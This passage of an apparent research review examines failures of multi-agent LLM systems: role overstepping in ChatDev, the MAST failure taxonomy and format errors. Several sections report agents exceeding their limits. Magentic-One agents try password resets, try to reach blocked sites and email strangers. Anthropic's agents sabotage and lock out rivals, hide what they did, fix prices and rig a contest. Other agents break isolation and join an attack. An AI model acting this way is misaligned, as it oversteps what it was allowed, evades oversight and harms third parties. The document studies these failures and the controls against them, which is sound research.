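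With two agents, the score ranges from one third, when they have completely swapped roles, to 1. It is 0.5 when each agent's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. Before retraining, Qwen scored 0.533 and Llama 0.501, so by this measure the CEO and CPO were almost indistinguishable. Yet by the marker test, more than half of their conversations had no overstepping, so the two methods measure different things.

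### What the retraining changed

Zhou and colleagues made training data by having Qwen generate ChatDev conversations and keeping only those in which both agents followed their roles and the required format. This is rejection sampling, a form of conversation filtering. They then fine-tuned both models on the conversations they kept, with an extra term in the training objective that rewards role clarity. They also trained versions without this term, so its effect can be measured separately. The test set had 500 tasks.

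| | Before retraining | Filtered conversations only | Filtered conversations and extra term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overstepping, Qwen | 46.4% | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| Overstepping, Llama | 43.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Role clarity, Qwen | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.908 |
| Role clarity, Llama | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.853 |

Training on the filtered conversations accounts for nearly all of the fall in overstepping. For Qwen, the extra term lowered it by another 2.2 percentage points, or 11 conversations out of 500, which could easily be chance. For Llama, the term made no useful difference.

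The extra term greatly increased the role clarity score, but it trains the model to raise that score. The score may also have risen without a matching change in behaviour. Zhou and colleagues keep the role description vectors fixed and calculate the behaviour vectors with the model they are training, so training can bring the two closer together even if the agents write the same words.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the researchers didn't train a model on the unfiltered conversations. They also used the same marker to select the training data and to test the result, so the models may partly have learned to write the marker correctly.

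In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o check each agent's output for overstepping. Its judgements matched human labels on 96–100% of a sample, depending on the role. With Qwen, fine-tuning like that of Zhou and colleagues reduced the share of ChatDev tasks with overstepping from 42.7% to 11.5%, so the improvement isn't just in formatting. The gain was much smaller in MetaGPT, another simulated software company, where the rate with Llama fell from 25.3% to 19.3%.

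### Orderly conversation and working software

The software improved much less than the conversations did. On a separate set of software requests, retraining with the extra term reduced Qwen's overstepping rate from 81.3% to 15.5% and Llama's from 62.3% to zero. Zhou and colleagues' "task success rate" rose only from 0.677 to 0.691 for Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 for Llama. They did not run this test without the extra term, so the term's effect on the software is unknown.

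"Task success" is also a generous name for the average of three measures: the share of programs with no unfinished placeholders, the share that compile and run, and the similarity in meaning between the request and the code. A program could do well on all three and still do the wrong thing. Qwen's programs ran slightly less often after retraining (95.6%, down from 97.1%). However, averaging may understate the gains. Qian and colleagues multiplied the three measures to get ChatDev's quality scores, and by that method Qwen's score would rise from 0.244 to 0.271 and Llama's from 0.188 to 0.262.

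Yang and colleagues found larger benefits. They compared several remedies on ChatDev with Qwen, using the same average for quality:

| Remedy | Tasks with overstepping | Software quality | Seconds per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 |
| Good and bad examples in the prompt | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 |
| LLM judge, then a new reply if needed | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 |
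| Variable steering | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 |
| Constant steering | 5.9% | 0.821 | 207 |

Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activity as it writes, to push it towards its assigned role. Yang and colleagues propose a variable version, in which a small detector estimates the probability of overstepping and adjusts the strength of the push.

Every remedy improved the software, so overstepping probably does some harm, but reducing it further did not always make the software better. The judge removed far more overstepping than the examples in the prompt did, but it took more than 50% longer and the software was about equally good. Constant steering led to the least overstepping but produced worse software than variable steering. Yang and colleagues also saw constant steering occasionally make agents that had been keeping to their roles produce meaningless output.

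One of their examples shows why overstepping a role and failing at the task can occur separately. A code reviewer, told only to comment and suggest revisions, listed the missing features and then wrote a new version of the program. This oversteps its role whether or not the new code works. If the reviewer had only commented, but on the wrong problem, it would have passed the role check and the program would still have been broken.

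## Magentic-One and groups of Claude agents: unrequested actions

When ChatDev's code reviewer wrote a new program instead of commenting on the old one, a developer could delete the unwanted text. Agents with a web browser or a command line can also send emails, change passwords and erase files, and deleting the conversation does not reverse these actions.

Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with a team of agents built on AutoGen. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes the team, which handles tasks involving websites and files. The system is dated, since it ran mainly on GPT-4o and current models are much stronger. But its designers tried to fix several weaknesses of group chat, and they openly reported what the agents did wrong.

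### The orchestrator and its two ledgers

Magentic-One has an orchestrator, which plans and gives instructions, and four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. (ComputerTerminal is ordinary software with no language model.)

The orchestrator first writes a task ledger of facts and educated guesses, much like the one Fourney described in the AutoGen talk. It then adds a plan in plain English that assigns each step to a worker. The agents don't have to follow the plan exactly.

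Before each turn, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger, noting whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. In an ordinary AutoGen group chat, the manager only decides who acts next.

Whenever the orchestrator finds a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. The agents keep working while the count is one or two, which gives them a chance to recover from small errors. Once the count passes two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses in its ledger, and writes a new plan. The agents also clear earlier messages from their contexts. This should stop an early mistake from affecting every later reply, although a false entry in the ledger could still survive.

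To measure the benefit of this orchestrator, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with AutoGen's standard group chat. Performance fell by 31% on the 165 public questions in GAIA, a benchmark whose questions take several steps and tools to answer. The replacement removed the ledgers, planning, loop detection and explicit instructions at once, so how much the replanning rule contributed is unknown.

Even the complete system was unreliable. On GAIA's test questions, where people scored 92%, it scored 32% with GPT-4o alone and 38% when o1-preview, an early reasoning model, handled the planning and coding.

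### Password resets and appeals for help

During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a site in WebArena, a benchmark made up of imitation websites. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In other runs, the agents noticed that a forum called "Reddit" in the task was not the real Reddit and tried to reach the real site, but network restrictions blocked them. They also accepted cookie notices and terms and conditions without asking anyone, though they refused to solve captchas.

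In a few cases, the agents sought help from people. They tried to post on social media and email textbook authors, and once they drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. Each attempt failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers intervened.

Most of these steps are sensible for someone who cares only about finishing the task. A person who can't log in often resets the password, for example. The same resourcefulness was useful in other runs. When Fourney and colleagues removed the two agents that write and run code, FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output. When they removed FileSurfer, the remaining agents looked for an online PDF viewer. That is a clever solution for a public document, but with a confidential one, the agents could end up uploading the file to a third-party website.

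The replanning rule may have encouraged some of this behaviour, since a stalled team has to think of something different to try. The paper doesn't say which actions followed a new plan.

Rewriting the prompts seems to have helped. Fourney and colleagues added a note that the forum only resembles Reddit, and they write that the agents sought human help "until prompted otherwise". They give no counts from before or after either change. In Microsoft's announcement of the system, they instead write "until explicitly stopped", which could refer to a new instruction or to a person ending the run.

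They mostly recommend limits outside the prompt. Developers should run the agents in containers, which isolate them from the rest of the computer, and give them only the access that the task requires. People should watch the logs during and after each run. The system should pause for human approval before an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting a file, sending an email or submitting a form. ConvoGen's second remedy, filtering finished conversations, happens too late to prevent such actions.

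### What the error logs showed

Fourney and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for more common faults in the logs. For each run, GPT-4o wrote a post-mortem to identify the root cause of failure, then gave the post-mortem a few short labels. It merged similar labels in batches, repeating this until the list settled or a set number of rounds had passed. The researchers developed the list on 200 randomly chosen logs and then applied it to all the logs.

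The most common label was for repeating actions that weren't working, such as running the same failed search without changing the query. The second was for finishing a task without checking the result, and the third was for getting lost in menus and web pages. The system was designed to detect repetition. One reason it was still the most common problem may be that the orchestrator ran on the same model as the workers, so whatever led a worker to try again could also lead the orchestrator to count the attempt as progress.

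The ranking is only a rough guide, because the paper reports no check of the labels against human judgement. One of the ten labels is for tasks that went well. Its examples include a smooth data migration and manuscript revisions that met every editorial instruction. These don't resemble the benchmark tasks, and GPT-4o may have invented them.

None of the ten labels covers unrequested actions either, though one concerns passwords and access restrictions, which is the closest. People noticed the attempted emails and the information request, but the automated analysis produced no category for them, perhaps because they were rare or happened in earlier runs. MAST, a larger study of how multi-agent systems fail, later used Magentic-One traces as part of its data.

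### Anthropic's game-building groups

Magentic-One's workers act one at a time under a single orchestrator. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers larger groups of much newer models, most of them without a leader. The agents were all versions of Claude and did not run on AutoGen. In the game-building experiment, each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Agents working at the same time can interfere with one another in ways that agents taking turns in a group chat do not, so some results apply to AutoGen better than others.

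Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours each to build a browser-based text fantasy game. The researchers tried five models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

The prompts "did not make much difference", according to Anthropic, and the games were consistently bad. They didn't run at human speed, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn.

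The models differed much more in how they handled the code. An agent submits work to the shared version of a program by opening a pull request, and the work is added only when someone merges it. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on newer models merged most of theirs.

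Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent contributed to, the researchers calculated the share written by others. They averaged these shares, giving more weight to files the agent had written a larger share of. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so its score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%.

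Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored very low on this measure. They avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, merged most of its work while sharing files to a fairly high degree. Its games were also poor, despite the better coordination.

The experiment is weak evidence against prompt tuning in general. When every game is bad, a small benefit from one prompt is hard to see, and Anthropic's figures for merging and sharing are averages over all three prompts. As Anthropic describes them, the prompts covered who should work with whom but included no instructions for resolving a conflict between two pull requests, which was the most visible fault in the older models. By contrast, ConvoGen's 30-token instruction addressed one specific fault, and changes to team prompts have helped in other systems.

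A hierarchy can work well when agents have a good record of finished work and a reliable way to check it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier project. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and a grader checked each submitted proof.

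In that earlier project, the first attempts had failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. A platform that recorded which pieces were still unproved solved the problem. Like Magentic-One's ledgers, the database keeps the state of the work outside the agents' conversation. The proof team also had a newer model than the game-builders and a very different task, and no program can check whether a game is fun the way a proof checker can check a proof. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the database.

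### Agents that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents ran on the same model and started at the same time, with little to tell them apart. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although Anthropic had given them no guidance on what to write about. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

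The same tendency that produces a nuisance like a duplicate branch name can also overwhelm a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system that could accept only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Similar behaviour can look like cooperation. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold products with identical wholesale costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Nobody had asked them to collude, but when they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

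This problem is likely to affect AutoGen too, where agents often share a model. If three reviewers each miss one bug in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one bug in a thousand gets past all three. Three reviewers who always miss the same bugs are no better than one. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, and giving them different roles should make their mistakes less alike. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

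Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model from the ones in the group, ideally one from a different family. The same reasoning applies to an LLM judge that filters conversations. Dialogues that are too similar can also spoil a dataset, even when each one is good. Anthropic doesn't break down its results on sameness by model, so they don't show whether newer models are more varied.

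### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups can also agree on a wrong answer because nobody mentions the facts that would change it. Psychologists study this with "hidden-profile" tests, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, according to *Consilience* (2026). All the members of a group are given some of the same facts, and each member also knows something the others don't. The shared facts favour one option, but all the facts together favour another.

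Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. They all know the same three good points about Ann and the same one about Ben, and each also knows a different good point about Ben. Each of them sees Ann ahead by three to two, but if they pool what they know, Ben leads by five to three.

People are bad at pooling information that only some of them have. A 2012 analysis of earlier experiments, cited in *Consilience*, found that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on private ones. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) included a test with humans, in which only 12.5% of answers were right before discussion when each person had part of the information, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all of it. Agents running on GPT-4.1 did well with all the facts, but in groups with private facts they mostly converged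 on the information they already shared.

Anthropic tested groups of four Claude agents on choices between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, with 400 trials for each model. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. In groups running on Mythos 5, a majority voted for the right option in about 85% of trials. With the other models, this happened in only 17% to 36% of trials, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

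Those lower scores mean that most of the models did about as badly as random voting, or worse, after a full discussion. If four agents each tossed their own coin, the right option would get at least three votes in 31% of trials. If the group tossed one coin and all voted accordingly, it would be right half the time.

This is the closest of Anthropic's experiments to an AutoGen group chat, and the result probably applies there too. The manager can't pass on a fact that no agent has written down. An agent may also mention its fact but not raise it again once the others seem to agree. Transcripts of such discussions could still look orderly.

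Prompting agents to give more weight to what only one of them knows could make them more likely to believe false reports, a risk shown by Anthropic's test of credulity. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose routes with about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. An agent that readily believes a lone source will do better on hidden profiles and worse when the source is lying. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the two abilities can improve together, but a blunt instruction to trust others more, or less, would probably help with one and harm the other.

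### Three agents with incompatible goals

The most serious unrequested actions came from an experiment in which each agent's instructions were reasonable on their own. Anthropic told three agents running on the same model to convert a Python program on a shared machine, each to a different language. The agents initially had no information about each other. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

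Whichever model they ran on, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes locking the others out of the machine or disguising what they had done. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was never resolved.

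Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to decide.

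The newer models were less peaceful than the count of endings suggests. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't necessarily make models better at coordinating and can let them take forceful action sooner.

A truce can also be an unrequested action. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for rules that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the task they had been set. They may have chosen well, but the people who gave the instructions should have decided which one to follow.

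This conflict is unlikely inside a single AutoGen group chat, where the agents normally share one task and can read one another's messages, but it could easily arise between two AutoGen teams that different people run on the same server. Adding one sentence to each prompt might prevent much of the damage. The sentence would tell the agent that others might be working there and that, if their goals conflict, it should stop and ask. Anthropic reports no test of such a prompt.

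### Unrequested actions in newer models

Despite the improvements in Anthropic's experiments, the newest models can still go beyond what people ask of them. In a British government hacking test with some safeguards turned off and internet access available, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated, and 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

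Anderson argues that a group doesn't necessarily share the safety properties of its members, so testing agents individually isn't enough. Anthropic's experiments support this, since the conflict over the program arose only when three agents with ordinary instructions met. Anderson also warns that training against one group problem can worsen another. Agents that learn to cooperate may defer too readily to a group that is doing wrong, while agents that learn to resist manipulation may become more stubborn about their own goals. The price-fixing is an example of the first danger, and the sabotage is an example of the second.

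The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked under controls much like those Fourney and colleagues recommended in 2024. Each agent had an isolated machine with no internet access and could reach the shared code and database only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

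## MAST: failures counted in 1,642 runs

The CAMEL paper described four recurring faults, and the Magentic-One team had GPT-4o produce ten labels. The two lists use different terms and cover different systems, so they can't show whether looping, for example, is more common than ignoring another agent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), and applied it to 1,642 runs of seven frameworks, including AG2 and Magentic-One.

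### How people and a model labelled the runs

Six experts began by reading 150 traces from AG2, ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent (which repairs software) and AppWorld (where agents use simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Spotify). The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts wrote down whatever went wrong, without a preset list of faults, and compared new cases with earlier ones. They stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure.

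Three annotators then tested whether the definitions were clear. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or removed definitions. By the end, their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88.

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators each mark a failure as present in 20% of cases, at random. They will agree 68% of the time, because both say "present" in 4% of cases and "absent" in 64%. If they actually agree 96% of the time, they are 28 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32, so kappa is about 0.88.

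These annotators had just spent about ten hours settling their disagreements, so newcomers using the same definitions might agree less. In a further round on Magentic-One and OpenManus, two systems that were not used in writing the list, kappa was 0.79.

Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, as an LLM judge to label the remaining traces. They gave it each trace with definitions of the 14 failure modes and a few worked examples, and it marked which modes were present. This cost about $1.80 per trace.

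### How accurate the judge was

On traces that people had also labelled, the judge was 94% accurate. It found 77% of the failures that people had found (recall), and 83% of the failures it reported matched a human label (precision).

The accuracy figure overstates how well the judge finds failures, because most labels are "absent". The three figures imply that people marked about 16% of the labels as "present", or roughly two of the 14 for each trace. A judge that always answered "absent" would therefore be 84% accurate but find no failures. For every 100 failures that people marked, o1 found 77 and reported about 15 others that people had not marked. Without the worked examples, its recall dropped to 0.62 and its precision to 0.68, but it was still 89% accurate.

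Misses and false alarms partly cancel out, so totals over many runs may be more reliable than the labels on any one run. But that depends on errors being spread fairly evenly across the failure modes, and the paper gives no accuracy for individual modes. Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated judge may confuse modes with similar symptoms. The test was also small, with 21 human-labelled traces and at most 294 labels, of which perhaps 46 were failures.

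### The 14 failure modes

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of recorded failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **System design** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task specification | The agents break a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | An agent goes beyond its role, perhaps acting like another agent | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | The agents needlessly repeat steps they have completed | 15.7% |
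| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | | **32.35%** |
| Conversation reset | The conversation starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
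| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent has an important fact but doesn't share it | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something different from what it reasoned | 13.2% |
| **Verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The agents stop before the work is done | 6.2% |
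| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checks | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agents check the work but do it badly | 9.1% |

The percentages add up to 100.05, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. Other counts in the paper confirm this. If the 15.7% for step repetition were a share of runs, it would equal only 258 of the 1,642 runs, but the judge recorded step repetition 327 times in just the 400 runs that used open models. A run can also contain several failures, and AG2 runs averaged between 2.2 and 3.1, depending on the benchmark.

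Repeating steps and failing to detect when to stop make up 28% of recorded failures, while disobeying a role makes up 1.5%. Loops were far more common than role-swapping in these runs. This may not hold for synthetic dialogue such as ConvoGen's, because the tasks were coding, mathematics, question answering and the use of apps and websites, and none had agents chatting in character.

The shares also depend on which systems supplied the runs. AG2 accounts for 597 of the 1,642, all of them on mathematics or exam questions, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus account for only 30 each. Another 200 runs used CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, and averaged 6.9 recorded failures each. The systems also had quite different problems; for example, AppWorld often stopped too early, and OpenManus tended to repeat steps. The most common failures in the table may therefore not be the most common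 ones in a developer's own system.

### Five examples

In one AG2 run, an assistant was given a mathematics problem about gift bows that didn't state the length of the ribbon or the size of a bow. The assistant correctly replied that it couldn't be solved. The other agent, a proxy that runs the assistant's code, told it to keep solving. The assistant asked for more information and received an identical message. The annotators labelled this failure "unaware of termination conditions". The proxy's message looks like a fixed reply from the program, which apparently had no rule for a problem without an answer, so a more capable assistant would probably have been stuck too.

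The example of a reasoning–action mismatch comes from HyperAgent, whose Navigator agent searches code for a Planner. While investigating a bug in Pylint, a tool that checks Python programs, the Navigator found the cause and wrote a possible fix in its reasoning. It then sent the Planner the code's location but not the fix, and the Planner began working out what to change.

In another HyperAgent run, the Navigator also thought of a solution and didn't pass it on, but the annotators labelled this run as information withholding and disobeying a role. Very similar behaviour can therefore count towards a mode with 13.2% of failures or one with 0.85%, so small differences between rows of the table may not mean much.

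An agent in a peer-review system ignored a correct answer from another agent. The problem was how many more hours a painter needed to finish 12 rooms, at seven hours per room, after painting five. The agent correctly calculated 49 hours for the remaining seven rooms, then wrongly subtracted the 35 hours already worked and answered 14. When it reviewed the other agent's answer of 49, it claimed to find a calculation error, although its own correction also came to 49. It rated its confidence in the review 10 out of 10 and kept 14 as its final answer.

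The last example, also from AG2, is a missing check. A pupil has forgotten one of nine quiz scores. The other eight add up to 570, and the average of all nine is 70. The assistant counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130. The correct answer is 60. With 130 as the missing score, the average would be about 78, so a simple check would have caught the mistake.

### Failures missing from the list

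MAST has no failure mode for actions that nobody requested, such as Magentic-One's attempted password resets, or for overlong turns like ConvoGen's. Cemri and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) separately lists six failure modes for organisations that control all their own agents. These include "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors. MAST includes neither. Monoculture collapse would be hard to find by labelling one trace at a time, because the evidence is the same error appearing in many places.

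Some MAST failure modes also depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that represent different people and hold private information. Its list of failures has no counterpart to MAST's step repetition, conversation reset or lost history, which it says depend on a shared process.

One response is to write a new list for each system. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, do this automatically from a system's traces. When they made lists for six domains, pairs of lists shared on average only 14% of their combined entries. But in a test on a small set of software repairs, the general MAST list provided most of the benefit. An agent solved 60% of the tasks with free-text feedback on its mistakes, 68% with feedback based on MAST and 70% with feedback based on a tailored list.

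### How often the runs failed

Cemri and colleagues report that the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates aren't comparable across frameworks, because each system had different tasks. In the paper's own tests, the same system, ChatDev, failed on 75% of one set of programming tasks and about 10% of another. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

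A run can complete its task and still contain recorded failure modes. The paper describes some modes as more "fatal" than others. For instance, not knowing when to stop appeared in 10% of failed ChatDev runs and in none of the successful ones. But the published percentages fit a sample of only ten successes and 20 failures, so that 10% is probably two runs.

### Better models or better design?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all these failures. They compare a team of agents to an organisation, which can fail catastrophically even when its members are very capable. Their main evidence is that changing ChatDev's prompts and workflow, but not its model, raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points. The framework also affected which failures occurred. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures of design and misalignment than ChatDev, but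 1.56 times as many verification failures.

This is good evidence that design matters, but it doesn't show how much a better model would help. In one of the paper's examples, ChatDev was asked for a Wordle game that picks a new word each day without a fixed word list, but it wrote one with a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues blame the way ChatDev interprets specifications, but a model that follows instructions better might have got it right.

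The paper's counts for open models allow a more direct comparison, because the researchers ran two models in two frameworks. Each figure is the number of recorded failures in 100 runs:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 801 | 580 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 293 | 213 |

Moving to the better model cut recorded failures by 63% in both frameworks. Moving from ChatDev to MetaGPT cut them by 27–28% with both models. Changing the model made more difference here than changing the framework, but the gap between the two models is very large, and MetaGPT was not designed to fix ChatDev's faults.

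The counts for individual failure modes support the design argument more strongly. In ChatDev, the better model reduced the runs in which an agent disobeyed its role from 45 to 4. But step repetition only fell from 97 runs to 96, and not knowing when to stop fell from 97 to 94. With the same Qwen model in MetaGPT, those two problems occurred in 35 runs and 3 runs, so their frequency in ChatDev probably has more to do with its design than with the model.

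Later work applies MAST to newer models. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, used it on 310 runs of ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. The agent was the same each time, and only the model changed:

| Model | Share of root causes found | Failure modes per failed run | Runs with lost history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
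| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

The best model found far more of the causes, and its failed runs contained about half as many kinds of failure as the worst model's. However, the test used a single agent with tools, so we can learn little from the results about how agents misunderstand one another.

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, looked at which failure modes distinguish failed ITBench runs from successful ones. Incorrect verification had the largest gap. It appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, and in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs and 50% of its successful ones. Part of the gap is probably definitional, since an agent that confidently submits a wrong answer has almost necessarily checked it badly. Step repetition was common in both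 groups, perhaps because diagnosing a fault often means looking at the same measurement again.

Jha and colleagues also redesigned the agent. In the original, the model decided what to investigate, called the tools and kept track of its findings. In the new version, the model judges one component at a time as a cause, a symptom or healthy. Ordinary code chooses the next component, records the judgements, and asks the model to reconsider when its view of a neighbouring component changes. The scores below, out of 100, reward finding the faulty component in most of three runs:

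| Model | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.6 | 86.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 92.1 |

The redesign helped every model and reduced the gap between the best and worst from 69 points to 13. But changing the model could help almost as much. Replacing GPT-5.1 with Gemini 3 Flash in the original agent would gain 66 points, compared with 78 for keeping GPT-5.1 and changing the design.

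The gain depended on putting the procedure in code. When Jha and colleagues described the same procedure in the original agent's prompt, GPT-5.1 found 2.9% of the faulty components in most runs, compared with 88.6% for the redesigned agent. The redesign relies on a map of which components depend on one another, so it wouldn't carry over directly to an open-ended conversation.

Newer models had not solved this kind of task by spring 2026. In a related test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), the best score in May was 47%, by Claude Opus 4.7, though stronger models have come out since. These figures aren't comparable with IBM's because the scoring differs. Taking more turns didn't necessarily help. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%.

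The conjecture that better models will not be enough is therefore plausible, at least for failures that come from the program itself, because no assistant can end a conversation if the software keeps telling it to continue. In a post about the IBM runs, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) recommend letting code, rather than the model, decide when to stop. But in both comparisons that varied the model and the design, a better model removed a large share of the failures with no change to the design, so the evidence doesn't support treating the model as secondary.

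### Format errors

Some failures are much simpler than anything in MAST. For *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reimplemented more than 20 methods, most of them multi-agent, in one codebase to compare them fairly. One method, AgentVerse, starts by asking a model to recruit a team by listing a set number of agents in a particular format. If the program can't read the list, the run may never produce an answer.

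With Qwen2.5-14B, format errors caused 57% of AgentVerse's failures on MATH (competition problems), 53% on MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and about 22% on GPQA (difficult science questions). All the other failures were wrong answers. (The GPQA percentages for the two kinds of failure add up to 102%, so at least one is slightly wrong.) MAST has no failure mode for format errors, so a judge using it would have to record them as something else, such as disobeying the task specification.

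Better models help here too. On MMLU-Pro, AgentVerse did much worse than the other methods with the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, but not with the 32B and 72B versions. Relaxing the format might also let the smaller models take part.

Tools were a bigger problem in another system, OWL-Roleplaying, which ran on GPT-4.1. It failed on 66% of GAIA tasks, and tool errors accounted for 45% of those failures. Huang and colleagues recommend more stable tools as well as agents that use them better.

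With Llama-3.3-70B, the paper's version of AutoGen averaged 53.8% across ten benchmarks, compared with 58.9% for the model alone. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, AutoGen scored 51.2% and the model alone scored 85.4%. The paper doesn't explain AutoGen's lower scores, so it is unclear whether format errors caused them.

A correct answer can also be counted as a failure because of its format. On MATH with Llama-3.3-70B, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but only 25.6% under a fixed text-matching rule. In a manual check, the language-model grader agreed with people more than 98% of the time, and the best rule-based grader 65% of the time. If the higher score is right, a filter using the text-matching rule would have discarded about two thirds of the correct solutions.

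## The same task run many times

MAST's counts don't show which failures would recur if the same agents repeated a task. Some differences between runs come from sampling, and others come from rounding in the hardware.

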